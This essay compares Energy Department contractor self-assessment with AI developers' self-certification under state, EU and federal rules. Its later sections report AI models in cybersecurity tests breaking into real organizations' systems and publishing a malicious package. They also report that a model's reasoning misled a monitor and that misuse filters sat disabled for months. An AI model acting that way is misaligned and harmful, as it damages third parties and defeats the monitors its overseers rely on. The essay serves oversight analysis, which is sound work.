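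DOE could keep most of the savings by letting the office repeat a random tenth of contractors' assessments without giving a reason. The order has no such exception. In a letter on the Senate Appropriations Committee's website (2026), Murray and Kaptur asked the acting Inspector General whether delegating key decisions to contractors makes it harder for DOE to monitor them, which is also the main question about this order.

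### Regulation from outside

Congress could instead give safety regulation to agencies that do not answer to the Secretary of Energy. In December 1995, a DOE advisory committee recommended outside regulation for nearly all of the department's nuclear facilities, with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) responsible for most worker safety. A year later, Secretary Hazel O'Leary endorsed a gradual transfer of nuclear safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Her successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first.

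DOE and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran pilots of simulated regulation at three places in the late 1990s: Berkeley Lab, a radiochemistry center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and a storage basin for used reactor fuel at Savannah River. NRC staff examined the facilities as though they were applying for licenses, but had no power to enforce the rules. The NRC thought it could regulate these facilities largely within its existing system, while DOE doubted that the benefits were worth the cost and gave up the idea in 1999.

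Any cost estimate depends heavily on how much DOE cuts its own oversight. Suppose a laboratory spends $3 million preparing for a license and $500,000 a year on fees. If DOE cuts its oversight by $1 million a year, the change pays for itself in six years. If DOE keeps all its inspectors because it still owns the site, the change never pays for itself and the laboratory must deal with two sets of inspectors.

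Outside regulation also stalled because DOE had so much influence over the process. In the early 2000s, DOE itself wrote the inadequate transfer plan for the science laboratories, and it had little reason to write a good plan for giving up its own authority.

There are also practical objections to outside regulation. Many DOE facilities are one of a kind, some are older than the NRC, and weapons work involves secrets that few outside inspectors are allowed to see. These objections are weaker for the science laboratories, which is a good reason to start there, as Congress tried to do. Transferring worker safety to OSHA would change the rules little because contractors already follow most OSHA standards. However, OSHA has far more workplaces than it can visit regularly, so a transfer might mean fewer inspections.

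An outside regulator would not replace self-assessment either. The NRC requires nuclear power plants to find and correct their own problems, and it inspects how well they do so. These plants record far more problems than DOE's contractors do and analyze them faster, which suggests that strong outside regulation and frank self-assessment can coexist. Regulation is probably not the only reason for the difference, because a power plant also loses money whenever its reactor shuts down unexpectedly, and it can compare itself with many similar plants.

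## How AI developers vouch for their own compliance in laws and proposals

No US federal agency licenses the most capable AI models the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so lawmakers have had to decide how far to accept a developer's own word. Under self-certification, a company states that it meets a requirement and the government accepts the statement without an outside check beforehand. California and New York rely on versions of this, as does the European Union for many AI systems. Illinois will add a third-party audit by a body that is neither the company nor the government. Some members of Congress want federal staff to do the checking.

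### California's published frameworks

California's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes a company's own safety promises legally binding. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a "frontier model", which the law defines as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, for example if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

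The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside evaluators. The company sets its own danger thresholds, and no state official has to approve them. DOE, by contrast, must approve a contractor's initial description of its assurance system.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it can also encourage vague ones. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 20%, while another promises to "consider appropriate testing". If both release a model without testing it, only the first has clearly broken its framework. The attorney general could argue that the second framework is too vague to comply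 with the law, and outsiders can compare the two documents, but the company that made the more useful promise still faces a greater risk of a penalty.

When a company releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It could apparently comply by disclosing that none did. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that neither California nor New York has anything like the Illinois audit requirement.

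SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company would therefore probably break the law by describing tests it never ran, but not by mistakenly calling a model safe after testing it properly. Outsiders might not be able to distinguish the two cases without the test records.

The law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, and must update anyone who does so every month on the investigation.

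Incident reports are another source of information, but the definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. The theft of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a model broke into another company's servers during a test, the break-in would usually not count if nobody got hurt, the damage stayed below $1 billion and the model did not deceive its developer. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

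The public will see little of what developers report to the state. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymized yearly summaries of them. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

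In August 2025 the bill still required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex, but the final law does not. Lawmakers made other late concessions, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and made the assessments of internal models confidential.

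### New York's supervisory office

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. The act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could make some requirements more specific without a new law, which may help with the problem of vague promises.

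Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the department before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, contacts and, for privately held companies, ownership. Developers also pay a share of the department's costs, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. These payments spare taxpayers the cost, but the information in the statement does not show that a developer's models are safe.

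New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, much less time than California allows. The attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report, but private citizens cannot sue under the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company above that threshold. The threat of bad publicity probably matters more than the fine to the largest developers, since the amount is negligible for them.

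### Europe's internal-control route

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies on self-assessment for many "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or grades exams. Article 43 of the Act lets the provider, usually the company that developed the system, use a procedure called internal control. Under Annex VI, the provider must:

1. Check that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
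2. Use the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the rules for high-risk systems, which cover subjects such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.
3. Check that the way it designed the system, and its plan for monitoring the system after sale, match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and can put the system on the market. No outside body needs to see the documentation first, but national authorities can demand it later. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is generally €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than a first violation could cost it in any of the American states.

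The Act requires providers of certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, to use an outside assessor unless they have fully applied recognized technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing assessment, which often involves an outside body. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have separate rules that do not use the internal-control procedure.

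Providers do not have to carry out these assessments yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now take effect on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as the hiring software, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

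The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were not ready. Standards are especially important for self-assessment because, without them, the company that sells the hiring software would also decide how accurate it needs to be.

### Illinois adds an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, copies much of California's law and adds the audit requirement that California dropped. The state House passed it by 110 votes to 0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). It was the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers.

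| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
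| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have relevant experience, including work with experts in frontier model safety.

These rules remove the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor still has a reason to go easy on a developer whose business it wants to keep. If an audit costs $2 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for another five years, a harsh report could put $10 million of future work at risk, even though the developer has to pay in full for this year's audit. Illinois could have reduced the problem by having a state agency assign the auditors or by limiting how long a developer can keep one, but the law does neither.

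The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read these materials on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions are understandable for a document that explains how to steal a model, but they may make it hard for another expert to check the auditor's work later.

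The audit mainly tests whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. If a company sets a danger threshold far too high and sticks to it, the auditor could find that it has complied. But the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail and recommend improvements if it finds material deviations from the rules. A good auditor might use this part of the report to point out that nobody at the company has the authority to stop a release.

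Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it redacts itself, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The report must name the people who did the audit and describe their methods and conflicts of interest.

It is unclear whether the state can demand the unredacted report. One provision gives officials access on request, but only "with redactions". Another exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some. The attorney general could perhaps get one through a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue, which the redactions might hide.

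Illinois also lets developers follow a federal rule instead of its own if the state designates that rule as equivalent. The federal rule must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires, so a federal law based only on self-certification would not qualify. Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary version of the same idea. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

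Under the accord, the companies agreed to monitor the risks of their models, set up internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to consider the results. According to its text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

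The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the six companies in early December, the White House published five commitments with dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

By December 31, 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.

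By January 31, 2027, each company is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls
- "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards have to exist, which is a little odd. The auditor might use that month to learn how the company works, but if it also helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own advice.

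Each company hires its own auditor, as in Illinois, but unlike Illinois, the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish and no fine for companies that ignore it. A company could meet all five of the accord's deadlines before anyone has tested any of its controls. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also does not define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise, one by letting a large technical team test its models for months and the other by paying a small firm to read its policies. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications for auditors, but she is right that the accord lacks these definitions. She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial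 relationships and an independent review of the auditors' work.

The companies were already taking or had promised some of the steps. The accord's main addition may be that all six made the same commitments publicly, which will make it easier to notice if one of them has no auditor in January.

### Checks by the government

Federal evaluators already test some models by agreement with the developers. On May 5, 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after release. The developers may give the center versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions can show whether a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents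 could still explain how to make them if someone found a way around the refusal.

The administration has since worked on a broader voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, following an executive order of June 2. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading developers met officials at the White House in August, but the government kept the framework private. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. If the rules stay secret, outsiders cannot judge how demanding the review is, and the public has to trust both the government and any developer that claims to have passed.

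Three proposals in Congress would make federal checks compulsory. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This would shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model, and the attorney general has to show later that the developer broke the law. Waiting for approval would delay releases, possibly for a long time if the regulator has too few qualified staff.

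The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see how a company uses a powerful model internally before applying to release anything, which a check at release might miss. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

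Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder because it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still let the regulator evaluate models and block a dangerous one, so a developer's own statement would not be final.

### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have the government license private organizations to check developers. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. Companies could choose among competing regulators, and the government would withdraw the license of any regulator that failed to achieve the outcomes. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such regulators would presumably oversee.

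California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers or their models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some legal protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

Legal protection could persuade a developer to accept an inspection that it would otherwise avoid, but it also makes a careless inspection more harmful. Suppose a verifier certifies a model after a week of superficial tests, and the model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers. The certificate, which the developer paid for, would make it harder for the hospital to win compensation. Without it, the developer would have had to defend its testing in court on equal terms.

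Competition between verifiers could make them faster and better at finding faults. It could also encourage them to be lenient, because developers choose which one to hire. The result depends on whether the government checks the verifiers' work and is willing to close one down. This oversight still requires public officials who understand the technology, although probably fewer than direct inspection would.

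### Arguments over self-certification

Supporters of self-certification worry most about delay. An approval process might hold up a harmless model for months, while a company can publish a framework without waiting for anyone. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to stifle AI and called its development a race with China that would have only one winner. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate, and that innovation includes work on making models safer.

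Scarce expertise is another argument for self-certification. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and regulators lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into good technical rules. Developers know their own models best and can test them at any stage of training. But the argument supports outside auditors and private verifiers as much as self-certification. Hadfield and Clark also think that relying too much on industry self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable.

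According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected to the Illinois bill, arguing that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet. This would be a fair objection to an audit requirement that took effect immediately, but it is weaker against one that starts in 2028, since firms have more reason to train auditors once a law guarantees them customers. Desai describes an early example of such auditing, in which the American accountants' professional body and the company AIUC combine a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents, which they repeat every quarter. These audits still fall short of judging whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon.

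Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what the public sees, since a full description of a model's defenses would help attackers, but they are a weaker reason to exclude every independent checker. Illinois addresses this with confidentiality rules and on-site reading, and the federal agreements let government evaluators work with versions of models that the developer would never release.

The main argument against self-certification is that companies have too much at stake to judge themselves. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a new model may have to postpone a release worth billions of dollars, and its competitors may not wait. This pressure can affect the result even if nobody lies, for example if an employee decides that a borderline test score is good enough.

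Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, doubts that the leading developers' intentions match the public interest closely enough to justify so much trust in self-policing. He pointed to the hacking incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 and expects such incidents to have greater consequences as models improve. The incidents are evidence that developers' controls can fail. Their disclosure also slightly supports self-reporting, although outsiders don't know how many incidents the companies did not disclose.

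Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, considers the accord too vague and thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. He argues that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing, while the American public bears the consequences. An auditor can tell a company's board that the company is taking too much risk, but cannot change what the company would lose if it alone slowed down.

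The other main criticism is that outsiders cannot verify many of the claims. A developer might state publicly that its model gives "no significant help" to someone making a biological weapon. To check this, a researcher would need the version without safeguards, the test questions and a sensible definition of "significant". Few people outside the company have any of these. California's lawmakers acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53. They found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that some reported too little, or too inconsistently, to protect the public. They made the reports compulsory, which helps with missing information but not with incorrect information.

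Some developers support regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the signing of the accord that AI has "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. A careful developer has a commercial reason to want common rules, because without them a competitor that skips expensive tests can release its models sooner. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a wider move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. Of the three states, only Illinois has made that move so far, and its first audits are more than a year away.

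## What the laboratory record implies for self-certification by AI developers

DOE's experience is most relevant to laws that accept an AI developer's statements without an outside audit, such as California's SB 53. DOE and these laws both rely on organizations to look for their own failings and report them, but DOE has more ways to check whether they have.

| What makes self-assessment checkable | DOE and its contractors | California and large AI developers |
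|---|---|---|
| Defined criteria | Six required elements, but no department-wide definition of an effective system | Ten required topics, with danger thresholds that the developer sets |
| Access to records | Contractors must keep assurance data available to DOE | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries that the developer writes |
| Resident inspectors | Field office staff at or near the site, with many vacancies in the cleanup program | None |
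| Significance ranking | Several levels, which the field office can question | One legal category, the "critical safety incident", with no shared scale below it |
| Paymaster's leverage | DOE can withhold part of the fee or decline to extend the contract | None, because the state does not pay the developer |
| Independent recheck | Enterprise Assessments, under tighter limits since August 2026 | No requirement |
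| False or careless statements | Daily penalties for nuclear safety violations, and less credit for misdescribing one | Up to $1 million per violation, except for reasonable statements made in good faith |

DOE's advantage is smaller in practice. It has leverage over pay, for example, but contracting officers at the three cleanup sites GAO audited could not recall ever marking a contractor down for poor assurance.

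Neither arrangement has good criteria, and an AI developer can also change its own criteria. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. An update is not necessarily a bad sign, since it can make a threshold stricter or clearer, but readers who compare two reports have to check whether the threshold changed.

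California's power to fine an AI developer is a poor substitute for the Department of Energy's control over a contractor's pay. If an honest report would delay a release and cost the developer $5 million, it would still save money by filing a false one and paying a $1 million fine, even if the state caught every false report. Reputation may matter more than the fine, especially to a developer that sells to banks and hospitals.

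### The argument from DOE's greater access

DOE owns the sites, pays the contractors, has staff there and has a contractual right to the assurance data. Self-assessment still missed serious problems, and federal staff often missed them too. An AI regulator with less access should therefore expect to miss more of them.

This is a good argument, but it treats two different failures as one. A developer may never notice a problem, or it may notice the problem and the regulator may never hear about it. Poor access makes the second failure more likely. It affects the first only indirectly, because people may search less carefully if they expect nobody to check.

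AI developers also have an advantage in finding their own problems. Most records at a DOE site exist because somebody decided to write something down, and no field office could review a full year of work at Hanford. An AI developer can automatically save a transcript of what a model does in a test, then use another model to search millions of transcripts.

DOE often had the information and did not use it. Before the 2012 break-in at Y-12, officials there received a daily list of broken security equipment. Suppose DOE can see 90% of a contractor's records and examines a tenth of those. Suppose an AI regulator can see 20% of a developer's records and examines half of those. The regulator would examine 10% of all the records and DOE 9%, despite the regulator having less access.

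The AI regulator might still be worse off. If the developer chose which 20% to hand over, the worst problems could be in the other 80%. The example also assumes a diligent regulator, whereas California's SB 53 does not require any official to repeat a developer's tests.

### The break-ins Anthropic reported

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations.

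The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.

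Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without Anthropic's search, they might never have learned of the attacks, which is good evidence that self-assessment has some value. California probably would not have required a report, because it defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

However, Anthropic looked for these incidents only after a competitor disclosed a similar one. The earliest of the three happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

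The first search was also incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside review had improved the self-assessment before METR investigated anything.

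Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models were misaligned, that they had been too ready to believe the real internet was a simulation, and that they had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

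DOE contractors have similar trouble when they classify a problem before they understand its cause. A company that accepted the July explanation might reasonably have put most of its effort into securing the test network. The September explanation means the models' training also needs work.

Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled the monitor as well. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior. Searching every transcript can therefore still miss incidents if the system doing the search makes the same mistakes as the model.

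Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes a separate problem found by outside testers. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's August report disclosed another failure, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, considers the report's most serious disclosure. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not work on the platforms where outside workers rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

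A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters. It had also switched off the logging, so suspicious exchanges never reached a reviewer. An auditor who asked for a random sample of flagged exchanges from these platforms would have found none and might have been reassured.

The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic could later use another model to search them. The search flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defenses, and 62 came from neither. The search could show what people had asked for, but only after eleven months of weaker protection.

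In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming information it did not have to disclose. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but did not expect the company to reveal them all. His favorable view depends on the assumption that Anthropic is not leaving out the worst, which outsiders cannot check from the published report.

### What METR learned from private records

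METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much access can matter. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier risk report's argument about AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticized the survey's sample size and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

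The August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

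The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than two, so a ban on false statements would do little about it. Without the private version, it would be hard to show that the sentence was materially misleading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

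*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered a different part of the August report and had much less evidence to work with, because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it did not redact anything and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find a gap in an argument, but it is much less likely to find a badly run test.

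METR's November assessment went further. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

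The public cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This right is useful because readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

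A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the unredacted evidence itself. It could do so without publishing the details, just as DOE can inspect a weapons plant without revealing how the weapons work.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15 while METR was still working on its November assessment, announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can still require some redactions. They are the closest equivalent at any AI company to the Safety Board's resident inspectors at nuclear sites.

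Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared evaluators such as METR to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the comparison is badly wrong because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

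Gyges is right that METR lacks a government supervisor's authority. A bank cannot turn away its supervisor, and a DOE contractor has to admit Enterprise Assessments, but Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests during the November assessment. Gyges goes too far, though, in saying that METR is no meaningful check. METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once, including in the November reviews, which came out after Gyges wrote.

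A legal right to information would help but would not guarantee access. The Safety Board has such a right, and DOE still denied eight of its requests in the first half of 2026.

Evaluators also need access early enough in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. "Our monitors cover every internal use of the model" would be much easier to check than "our safeguards are strong". Apollo wants to do this kind of work and so has an interest in promoting it, but the advice is sound. DOE's effectiveness declarations would also have been more useful if they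 had contained claims that somebody could disprove.

Other developers may give evaluators less access. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### Are the known failures typical?

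Investigations that follow accidents may make DOE's contractors look worse than they are. The 2024 Enterprise Assessments study avoided this bias and still found that contractors had mishandled 26% of the recorded problems. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for an AI company.

The AI evidence is selective in a different way. Anthropic appears in so much of it partly because it published its mistakes and gave METR access. A developer that disclosed nothing would look better, whether or not it was safer. Heavy penalties for every disclosed failure would make this bias worse. The same problem is one reason for DOE to offer lower penalties to contractors that report their own violations.

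### Who bears the losses

A better objection to the comparison is that AI developers bear more of their own losses. DOE generally covers its contractors' cost overruns, but an AI developer that leaks customer data or has to withdraw a faulty model pays most of the resulting costs itself. It therefore has a stronger financial reason than many DOE contractors to look for ordinary faults.

This reason is much weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a company would earn $500 million by releasing a model without further tests, and the release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad idea for society. But if the company is worth $300 billion, it cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $300 million and it would still gain from the release.

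A company that bears its own losses also has a reason to keep quiet about dangerous faults, because the news would frighten customers. It may search hard for a fault, fix what it can and tell nobody. That is better than not searching, but the regulator would not learn about faults that other developers might share.

### How large an outside recheck must be

An outside inspector can check a sample of a company's closed issues instead of repeating the whole self-assessment. Suppose the company mishandled a share p of its closed issues, and the inspector picks n closed issues at random. If the inspector recognizes every mishandled issue in the sample, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n.

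If the share of issues a company mishandled, p, is 25%, about the rate in the 2024 study, then ten files will show no mishandled issues about 6% of the time, since 0.75^10 is 0.056. Ten files are therefore usually enough to reveal a problem this common. For a 95% chance of catching at least one mishandled issue, the inspector needs to check n files, where n is the smallest number that makes (1 − p)^n 5% or less.

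| Share of issues mishandled | Files needed | Files needed if the inspector recognizes only half the mishandled ones |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11 | 23 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

If an inspector needs half a day for each file, checking 59 files would take about 30 working days and checking 299 would take about 150. The METR team had roughly 138 working days for its November assessment (two and a half people for eleven weeks), so a team of that size could comfortably check 59 files but would run slightly short of time for 299.

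A clean sample can miss real problems. If a company mishandles 2% of its issues, a random sample of 59 files will include no mishandled ones about 30% of the time. The sample also gives only a rough estimate of the mishandling rate. If 15 of the 59 files (25%) are mishandled, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 16% to 38%. That is precise enough to justify a closer look, but not to rank two similar companies.

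For serious problems, the inspector should usually read every file. If a company has 40 such files and has mishandled two, the inspector would need to read 31 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one, so there is little reason to leave the other nine unread.

Random checks are also a poor way to find very rare events. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006. Each of the six contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work by the model. An auditor choosing runs at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. Searching for specific signs, such as unexpected internet access, makes much more sense, and the auditor can test whether the search works by hiding a few known cases among the transcripts.

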